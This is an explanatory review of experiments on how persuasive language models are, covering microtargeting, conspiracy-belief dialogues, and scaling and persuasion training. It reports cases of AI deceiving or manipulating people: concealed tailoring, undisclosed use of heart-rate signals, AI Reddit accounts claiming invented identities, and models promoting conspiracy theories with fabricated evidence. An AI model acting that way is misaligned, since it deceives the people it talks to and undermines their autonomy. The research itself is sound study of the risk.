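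Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied microtargeting, the fitting of political messages to individuals or small groups, using ads matched to readers' personalities. They were concerned about a "manipulation machine" that would infer someone's personality from the text they consume and then generate a suitable ad without human help. Across four studies, they found evidence that tailoring made the ads more persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, then ran three studies comparing targeted with non-targeted messages, with and without a pop-up warning. The warning did not remove the advantage of targeting, so if the effect is real, telling people about it is not enough to protect them.

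### The same model with and without a profile

The cleanest test uses the same model throughout and varies only the information it receives about the reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports such a test with 8,587 Americans and static messages of about 200 words. GPT-4 wrote the messages live in July 2023, one for each participant who read one. Some participants got a message written without any information about them. Others got one based on between one and nine facts they had just reported, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation, party and political engagement. A third group got messages based on deliberately wrong facts, and a control group read nothing.

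The model also had instructions to hide the tailoring, because readers tend to think less of a message once they notice that it is tailored. The table gives the effect on support for each position, in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Issue | Correct profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
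| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, messages written without a profile did slightly better than those written with a correct one, although the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.23). That P value implies a 95 percent interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the benefit of a profile. The experiment therefore makes a gain of 2 or 3 points unlikely for messages of this kind, but it does not show that profiles hurt on average. On China and NATO, the disadvantage of the profile was statistically significant. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no message could raise it much, so the results on that issue are uninformative.

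On average, false profiles did clearly worse than no profile, and on NATO they did much worse than correct ones. GPT-4 must therefore have been using the information in ways that affected readers. Comparing only correct with false profiles would suggest that correct data brought a gain of 1.7 points, and on NATO a large and significant one, even though the campaign would have done at least as well with no data. Matz and colleagues' contrast between liberal and conservative messages can mislead in the same way.

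More data did not help either. Each additional fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which could be chance, and no single trait was more useful than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons. The best argument for a policy may depend on the policy rather than the reader. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may be right about the average member of a group and so write to a stereotype that puts off the many members who do not fit it. An instruction to use somebody's religion and occupation may also pull the model away from its strongest arguments when neither has much to do with sanctions on China.

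The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as proof that AI can't make personalized persuasion work. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), since they had tested only one model with one set of instructions. They repeated their earlier suggestion that the result might be a lower bound on what models could do. But a better model also writes better generic messages, so the advantage of a profile grows only if the model improves faster at tailoring than at arguing in general.

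Argyle and colleagues found a similar result in May 2024 with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on school teaching. One group read a generic message from GPT-4, and another read a message based on a longer profile that included income, marital status, city and ideology. Both kinds of message had effects of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear difference between them. The researchers estimated that the studies could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from personalization.

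Every message argued against the participant's existing view, so even the "generic" message depended on one fact about the participant. The model that argued directly in conversation had the same profile as the model that wrote the tailored message. The conversation therefore differed from the generic message in both its format and the information the model had about the participant.

The *Science* study has by far the most data on personalization within a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. In the simplest, they put the participant's first rating, and the written explanation for it, into the model's instructions. In another, they trained models on past conversations together with the ratings, the explanations and nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender, ideology and party. In the last, they trained a second model, called a reward model, on the same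 information to predict which of several possible replies would change that participant's opinion most, and the system sent that reply.

Personalization added an average of 0.43 points when pooled across methods and experiments, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, because the interval excludes zero, but it is less than a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation and less than a fifth of what the instruction to concentrate on facts added. Because this is an average, the gain could still be much larger for a few listeners.

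### Why the results differ

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), calls the findings on personalization conflicting and suggests that the conflict comes partly from differences in how researchers define and implement it. Looking at the comparisons side by side supports this view.

| Study | What changed | Compared with | Difference |
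|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, headline result | Opponent became GPT-4 and had a profile | Human without a profile | +81% odds |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected comparison | GPT-4 had a profile | GPT-4 without one | +49% odds, may be chance |
| Matz and colleagues, political messages | Message fitted the reader's ideology | Message for the opposite ideology | About $2 in $100 per standard deviation of ideology |
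| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 had a profile | GPT-4 without one | −1.4 points, may be chance |
| Argyle and colleagues, static messages | GPT-4 had a profile | GPT-4 without one | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science* | Model had the listener's views, and in some methods a profile | The same kind of model without them | +0.43 points |

The large headline figure comes from a comparison in which more than the profile changed, and Timm and colleagues combined even more changes. They had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini and read static arguments, in six encounters each. The most successful version of the model used both a profile and invented statistics. It moved people toward its side 51 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a text written by a human. The difference could come from the profile, the invented statistics or the debate format, and with only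 33 people, part of it could be luck.

Sample size explains much of the remaining difference between the two results. Salvi and colleagues' corrected comparison rests on about 150 people with each version of GPT-4. A rough conversion puts their result on the same scale as the *Science* result. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for the first answer, a 49 percent increase in the odds is equivalent to a gain of a little over 4 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 9. The *Science* result of 0.43 points lies inside that interval, so the two experiments do not contradict each other, though the larger one is far more precise.

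Small studies can also exaggerate effects. Given the width of Salvi and colleagues' interval, a statistically significant result would have required GPT-4 with a profile to have about 53 percent higher odds than GPT-4 without one. By the same conversion, that is close to 5 points, or about eleven times the gain in the *Science* study. If the true benefit is around half a point, any experiment of that size that finds a significant benefit must overstate it many times over. Journals and readers pay more attention to significant results, so the early literature on a small effect tends to make it look large.

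Another explanation is that a model without a profile can get information about the person from the conversation. Over seven turns, people say what worries them, and the model can respond. If the listener's main objection comes up in the second turn, having it in the first adds very little. The simplest method in the *Science* study gave the model people's written reasons in advance, so it measured the benefit of having those reasons from the start. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 had less opportunity to gather such information, because it had three fixed turns and wrote only one or two sentences in each. A profile might help more in an exchange that short.

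This can't be the whole explanation, though. A profile should help most when a model writes a static message, because the model never hears from the reader, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit there. The more likely reason is that demographic facts are poor guides to which argument will work. Two women of 45 with the same job and party may oppose a tax for different reasons, and a model would learn more about either woman's objection from one sentence she wrote than from nine facts about her background.

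Argyle and colleagues had a model reduce each of their messages to its core argument. The arguments largely overlapped whether or not the writer had a profile, but their presentation differed. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without a profile, but suspect that the profile changed which issues it brought up. If a profile mostly changes the wording, we would expect a small effect, and a method that found better arguments for each person could still have a much larger one.

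None of these experiments isolates the effect of answering people's own reasons, which the dialogues about conspiracy beliefs also rely on. To isolate it, researchers could have a model reply to one person's objections, then show the same replies to a second person who holds the same opinion for different reasons. The length and factual content would be the same for both people, but only the first would get answers to their own objections.

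The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because only one of its 12 comparisons of models with humans involved a personalized model, GPT-4 with a profile in Salvi and colleagues' debates. It could not include experiments that compare a model only with itself, such as Hackenburg and Margetts's. Across the 12 comparisons, which covered 17,422 participants, models and humans showed practically no overall difference in persuasiveness (Hedges' *g* of 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09).

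Results in the meta-analysis vary between studies by more than chance would produce, and about 76 percent of the variation appears to reflect real differences between the studies. A model combining which AI system the researchers used, whether it held a conversation, and what the topic was explains most of those differences. But the model fits five coefficients for these features to only 12 data points, so it would probably explain a good deal even if none of the features mattered. Hölbling and colleagues warn of this and list personalization among the questions for future research.

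### An unauthorized test on Reddit

All these participants knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid that by posting AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly credit any commenter who changes it. They did not ask the users or the moderators for permission. Some comments were generic. For others, a model guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from earlier posts and tailored the reply to them. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had succeeded there before.

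The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish it. A draft had reported that the AI accounts succeeded several times as often as human commenters. That figure deserves little weight, because the work was never peer reviewed and outsiders can't check the data. Human commenters choose which posts to answer, so they are not a randomized comparison group. Success was measured by public credit on the forum, which is not the same as a private rating of agreement. Some of the AI accounts also claimed invented identities and experiences, which may have helped them whether or not they tailored their replies. Even without these problems, the figure wouldn't measure what the tailoring added, because it compares AI with humans, as Salvi and colleagues' headline figure does.

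### Heart rate and pupils

Unlike age and party, a listener's reactions change during a conversation, and some are involuntary. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could use these involuntary reactions. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after each turn and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

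In the first half of the session, before the sensing was disclosed, people rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across the whole session, sensing was associated with an extra opinion shift of 0.57 on the seven-point scale (about 9.5 points out of 100, with an interval from 1 to 18). People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it. After the disclosure, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33, but because the disclosure always came in the middle of the session, the smaller gap could also reflect tiredness or familiarity.

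If the extra shift held up, it would be more than twenty times the gain from personalization in the *Science* study. But the experiment had 24 participants, so the result is as much a reason for caution as for alarm, and the design can't establish whether the measurements had any effect. In the sensing conversations, the model received both the measurements and instructions to adapt to the person, while in the others it received neither. About 68 percent of its replies in a typical sensing conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent in the others, and the sensing conversations were slightly shorter. People may just find a chatbot more convincing when it makes statements instead of asking questions.

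A preliminary test with recorded remarks gives some idea of how the measurements and the instruction work together. Four judges, who did not know what information the model had, looked for signs that its replies adapted to emotion. They saw them in nearly all cases when the model had both, in 15 percent with the instruction alone and in 3 percent with the measurements alone. So the measurements changed how the model wrote, but the judges did not assess whether it had identified the emotion correctly. A follow-up could keep the instructions the same and give the model another participant's heart rate. If people were persuaded just as often, the effect would not have depended on information about them.

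## Conversations that weaken or create conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people, are hard to talk people out of. Many psychologists have argued that believers hold on to them to satisfy needs, such as certainty or a place in a group, and therefore ignore evidence against them. Another possible explanation is that believers seldom hear a rebuttal of their own reasons. If one person thinks the moon landing was faked because of the flag and another because of the missing stars, an article about the flag won't persuade the second. A language model can ask a believer for their reasons first and then respond to those.

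### Three rounds of rebuttal

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tried this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The procedure had six steps:

1. Participants described a theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answers into a one-sentence statement.
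3. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out people who had not named a conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50.
4. The researchers randomly assigned about 60 percent to talk about the theory. The rest had a control conversation about American medicine, firefighters, or cats and dogs.
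5. In the conversations about the theory, the model received the person's reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. Three rounds followed, lasting about eight minutes in all, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words.
6. Participants rated the same statement again.

In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group (95 percent interval 13.8 to 19.7), and more than a quarter of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. The effect was still there two months later. Participants in this study had first rated a list of 15 well-known theories, which might have suggested ideas to them. In the second study, which omitted the list, the effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7).

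Costello and colleagues compare these results, standardized effects of 1.15 and 0.79, with a meta-analysis of earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, which found an average of 0.16. The real gap is smaller, because the 2024 study only admitted people from the top half of the scale, which reduced the variation in answers and so inflated the standardized effect. With a standard deviation of 30 points instead of about 15, the first study's effect would be 0.56. Some of the earlier studies also tested arguments against a theory on people chosen at random, most of whom probably didn't believe it much to begin with.

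The conversations also affected theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in the other theories on the list fell by 3.1 points after a conversation about the person's own theory and rose by 1.6 after a control conversation. Most people already doubted most of the list, so their ratings had little room to fall. Among theories that a participant had rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. Some fall is expected even in the control group, because these ratings were picked for being high. The spillover onto these theories was therefore about 6 points, a little over a third of the effect on the theory discussed.

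### Removing one feature at a time

Besides presenting evidence, these conversations are long and friendly, and the instructions describe the machine as neutral and non-judgmental. To find out which features matter, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 believers and changed one feature in each condition. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

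| Condition | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from the standard dialogue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 | |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Adversarial | The instructions called the conversation a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Just-the-Facts | The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
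| Concise | The model kept its replies short | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| No Facts | The model could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the person's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants gave the first rating before explaining their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
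| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 | |
| Single Message | One tailored message replaced the dialogue | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Control | The conversation was about something else | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

Only the ban on factual argument clearly weakened the effect. The other changes may still matter somewhat, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the effect being studied. Telling people about the AI's aim, for example, could reduce the effect by a third, and the experiment might miss it. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that any feature other than factual argument accounts for most of the result.

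The Overt and Adversarial conditions removed the appearance of neutrality, and belief fell by about as much as before. The AI label doesn't seem to be essential either. *Just the Facts* cites *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), which found similar reductions when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by a separate team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), concludes that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. The source can still matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to see a model as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive. None of the conditions in *Just the Facts* made the model look partisan.

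In the Just-the-Facts condition, the model also did as well as the standard version, despite making far less effort to build rapport and find common ground. In the No Facts condition, it built as much rapport as usual. It told participants that it disagreed with the theory, then turned to stories, analogies and feelings. About nine in ten of its opening messages acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the person to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

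The Concise condition complicates the idea from the policy experiments that more claims mean more persuasion. Short replies contained 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 for standard ones. At the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for policy issues, short replies should have been about 2.6 points less effective. They were an estimated 2.7 points more effective, and the interval excludes a loss as large as the predicted one. This doesn't refute the idea, because the two studies counted claims differently and a logarithmic relationship would predict a smaller loss. But a few claims could produce most of the persuasion, and a model told to be brief could keep those. Costello and colleagues also suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it.

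### Politeness and small concessions

After debating a chatbot for eight minutes, a participant may lower a rating out of politeness or because the researchers seem to want it. If that explained the effect, announcing the AI's aim in advance should have made the effect larger, but it did not. The No Facts condition is an even better test. The chatbot still said that the theory was false, so participants who wanted to please knew to lower their ratings, yet belief fell by only 3.8 points.

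Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, ran a replication that included another test of whether participants reported less belief out of politeness. Three of the team, including Costello, had also worked on the 2024 study. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group talked to it about working from home. A third group also discussed working from home with it, then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This message revealed the study's purpose but offered no counterargument.

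Discussing the theory lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation did, and by 9.3 points more than the control conversation followed by the message. The message alone therefore lowered belief by a little under 4 points. That is close to the result of the No Facts condition, and it suggests that politeness accounts for no more than about a third of the effect. Politeness could account for more, though, since people may feel more obliged to give way to someone who has made good arguments than to someone who has made none.

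There is also good evidence that participants gave up more than a detail of their theories. The statement they rated often included their own evidence, so a person who thinks the government planned the September 11 attacks because of how a building fell could accept an explanation for the building, lower the rating, and go on believing in the plot. But belief fell by at least as much in the Abstracted Summary condition, where the statement contained only the general claim. Rabb and colleagues also had participants rate a fixed survey item about the theory and found an effect of 11.7 points. In the first 2024 study, 303 people had chosen a theory that closely resembled one on the list of 15, and their ratings of the listed version fell by 12.0 points more than in the control group. The spillover to other theories supports the same conclusion.

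Changing people's belief in a conspiracy theory does not necessarily change how they feel about the accused group. Rabb and colleagues found no overall effect on how favorably participants viewed Jews. Among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, favorability rose 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the control group.

### Tailored facts and generic facts

None of these experiments tested untailored facts, although the 2024 study started from the idea that rebuttals fail because they are not tailored. Even in the Just-the-Facts condition, the model received the participant's explanation and an instruction to address any particular claims in detail. In the Single Message, the model also replied to the participant's own reasons. The Abstracted Summary changed only the statement that participants rated, so the conversation was just as tailored.

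The No Facts condition doesn't separate the effect of facts from the effect of tailoring, because its instructions changed both. The standard instructions told the model to persuade the user that the theory was unsupported "based on their reasoning", and the No Facts version left those words out. The model still received what the person had written, but it wasn't told to build on it and could hardly have rebutted anything without evidence. Part of the lost 7 points may therefore come from failing to answer people's reasons at all.

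Some indirect evidence suggests that tailoring should help. Rabb and colleagues sorted the claims that participants made in support of their beliefs. Sixty percent of the claims supporting the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population were each made by only one participant. For the other five theories, the share was between 31 and 53 percent. An article that answers the ten most common arguments would miss many of these claims. But people may not need an answer to every argument they can list, and a strong general case against the theory might work nearly as well as a tailored one.

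### One message or a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinions on policy issues clearly further than a static message. GPT-4o's static message had 68 percent of the effect of its conversation, and GPT-4.5's had 66 percent. *Just the Facts* found no reliable difference between a single message about a conspiracy theory and a full dialogue. The message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. The proportions in the two studies are similar, since both policy figures fall inside that interval. The main difference is that the policy study was larger, and so precise enough to establish a gap that the smaller study could only suggest.

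A single message might also really work better on conspiracy theories than on policy issues, because the conspiracy messages were more like a conversation. The model was responding to two answers in which the participant had explained the belief, while the policy messages were written without such information. If a conversation helps mainly by bringing out a person's objections, most of that benefit was available before the first reply.

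About 5 percent of the people in the dialogue left before giving a final rating, compared with less than 1 percent of those who read one message. When the researchers assumed that the people who left had not changed their minds, the dialogue's effect was 12.5 points and the message's was 10.3.

### Who takes part

All of these participants were paid to take surveys and were willing to describe their belief and argue about it. They signed up without knowing the subject, and few left once they learned it. The 2024 study also included a replication on Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to be inattentive and mostly take commercial surveys. The effect there was 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1), so the result does not depend on unusually diligent participants.

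The experiments leave out people who avoid surveys or keep their beliefs from researchers. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the researchers excluded 1,828 of the 3,988 people who entered because they did not describe a conspiracy belief, but some of them may have had one they preferred not to mention. Costello and colleagues did not test people who are active in conspiracy groups, and they think it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. The experiments support an effect of 11 to 17 points only among believers who have the conversation.

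### Models that argue for the conspiracy

If persuasion depends on facts, false theories should be harder to promote than to debunk, because fewer facts support them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75, which left room to move in either direction. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

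The first three experiments used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed by further training, the standard version, and the standard version instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
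|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When allowed to lie, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they debunked them, although debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations. The newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but they also wrote about twice as much.

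These experiments had no control group, so the figures are changes from the first rating to the second, including any drift that would have happened without the conversations. Drift would affect both groups equally, so it matters little for the total distance between them, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment. But it could change whether promoting or debunking appears easier. If ratings would have risen by 1 point anyway, the first pair of effects would be 12.6 points for promoting and 13.1 for debunking, which reverses their order.

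The participants had also picked theories they already half believed. In the first experiment, average belief rose from about 55 to 69 out of 100, still well short of certainty. The experiments don't show that a model can persuade someone who rejects a theory to believe it, or turn a believer into a fanatic.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. Promotion became less effective for two reasons, each accounting for about half of the drop. In 15 percent of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began to present accurate information. Belief in those cases fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85 percent, the model argued for the theory but had weaker material, and belief rose by roughly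 8 points.

On policy issues, by contrast, false claims brought no detectable advantage, probably because policy positions usually have plenty of true facts in their favor. Automated fact-checking rated 91 percent of these conspiracy theories as false, so fewer true facts were available to support them. Even so, models that made more false claims were not always more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief by more.

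Participants did not seem to notice when a model was misleading them. After the first experiment, they rated the model as about equally unbiased whether it had promoted the theory or debunked it.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, argued for the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations in which it was instructed to do so. In most of the others, it argued against the theory. Belief fell by 14.0 points in the group where the model had these instructions. A capable model can therefore have safeguards that work against this kind of request, but three of the four developers had not built them into the models tested.

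### Undoing the damage

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false information, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

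Costello and colleagues print one of these conversations, with a participant who suspected that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behavior. The participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99 after the model argued for it, then fell to 10 after the correction. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such swings occur.

The correction undid the average effect relative to people's own starting point, but they still believed their theory more than people who had only heard the case against it. Those who had only heard the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. Those who had first heard the case for it, and then the correction, ended 6 and 10 points higher than that. Some of the misleading conversation's influence may have survived, or the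 correction may have been less persuasive than a full debunking because it was meant to rebut particular claims.

A correction outside the laboratory would also face worse conditions. In this experiment it came within minutes, from the same researchers who had arranged the deception and now admitted it, and the correcting model had the exact claims it needed to answer. Participants must have felt more pressure to lower their ratings than in any of the experiments above. A correction aimed at false claims also has less to correct when a model misleads people with true ones. In the conversations whose claims scored highest for accuracy, the standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

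## Whether larger or specially trained models persuade more

In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a theory by 23.2 points, about twice as much as GPT-4o. If every generation of models improved that much, the effects researchers measured in 2024 and 2025 would already be out of date. Companies can improve a model by making it larger and training it on more text, or by changing its post-training, the later training that shapes how it behaves. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, but a small group can retrain a small one. The risk of rare, large effects therefore depends partly on whether persuasiveness comes from size or post-training.

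### Persuasion and training compute

Researchers usually measure a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token of text (a token is a word or part of a word). A model with half a billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The largest models take tens of thousands of times as many, so researchers plot persuasion against the logarithm of compute. A scaling result is the slope of the line through those points:

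$$E = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

Here $E$ is the average effect, $C$ is the compute, and $b$ is the number of points each tenfold increase in compute adds. A straight line on such a plot means diminishing returns. If going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds $b$ points, the next $b$ points take another 90 units, and the $b$ points after that take 900 more.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, found that static messages from the most advanced models were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of their size or smaller. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. The models ranged from about 70 million parameters to GPT-4, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field.

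In the study, published in *PNAS* in 2025, larger models seemed to persuade more because they were better at the basic task of writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do that, making it larger does little to improve a single message.

Size might matter more in a conversation, which is more demanding because the model has to follow what the other person says and answer sensibly for several turns. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models, the largest of which took about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Some were open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers trained most of these further on the same 100,000 ordinary dialogues, which taught them to chat but not to persuade. They used the companies' own models unmodified. The table shows some of the results.

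| Model | Compute, as a multiple of the smallest model's | Average effect (points, 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| **Open models with the same post-training** | | |
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 23 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 180 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 880 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 5,100 | 8.7 |
| **Models with their developers' post-training** | | |
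| GPT-3.5 | about 360 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | about 5,300 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | about 5,300 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 29,000 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 64,000 | 9.1 |

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the open models with the same post-training, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25).

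Among the models with their developers' post-training, the estimated gain from scale was only 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85), which could be chance. GPT-3.5 was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with about a fifteenth of the compute. Grok-3 used the most compute but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Differences in post-training may be hiding a benefit from scale, or scale may matter less once a company has trained a model well.

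### What a hundredfold increase would add

A hundredfold increase in compute is two tenfold steps, so the overall slope predicts a gain of about 3.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues start from an average of 10.6 points for the most advanced models of the time, and this gain would raise it to 13.8. The predicted gain ranges from 2.1 to 4.3 points across the slope's interval, and is only 0.6 points using the slope for developers' models. At the overall slope, doubling the 10.6 points by scale alone would require nearly five million times the compute.

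This prediction is less certain than the interval suggests because the compute figures for the commercial models are estimates, mostly by the research organization Epoch AI. The figure for GPT-4.5 relies on remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

The gains from more compute may also shrink as models grow. Between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the effect rose by about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in compute. From there to the largest Llama, it rose by about 1.4 points per tenfold increase. A curve predicted the open models' results somewhat better than a straight line, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Hackenburg and colleagues kept the line. If the curve is right, the next hundredfold increase in compute would add less than 3.2 points. There may also be a limit to how far any argument can move people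 in ten minutes, and companies may not be able to keep paying for more compute.

A new commercial model could be more persuasive than the line predicts, because the line reflects only changes in compute and new models usually get new post-training as well. The two versions of GPT-4o show how much this can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two had about the same compute, yet the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. That is slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version also made more claims, and a smaller share of them were accurate.

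OpenAI does not publish the details of its post-training, so outsiders can't tell which change made the model more persuasive. Nothing suggests that the company was trying to make it better at political argument. A model's persuasiveness can therefore rise noticeably in an ordinary update.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically for persuasion, using two methods. In the imitation method, they took about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment and trained a model to write similar replies.

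The selection method does not change the persuading model. That model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations and was like the one used in the personalization tests.

A simple calculation shows what determines the gain from selection. Suppose the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the replies' true persuasiveness. If the system picks the best-scoring of $k$ candidates, the expected gain for that reply is

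$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so extra candidates soon stop helping much. The system gains more from a reward model that predicts well, or from candidates that really differ. If the persuading model writes nearly the same reply every time, even a perfect reward model has nothing to choose between.

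The results below are average effects in points relative to the control group. The researchers could not apply the imitation method to most of the commercial models because the companies do not release them for retraining.

| Persuading model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
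| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
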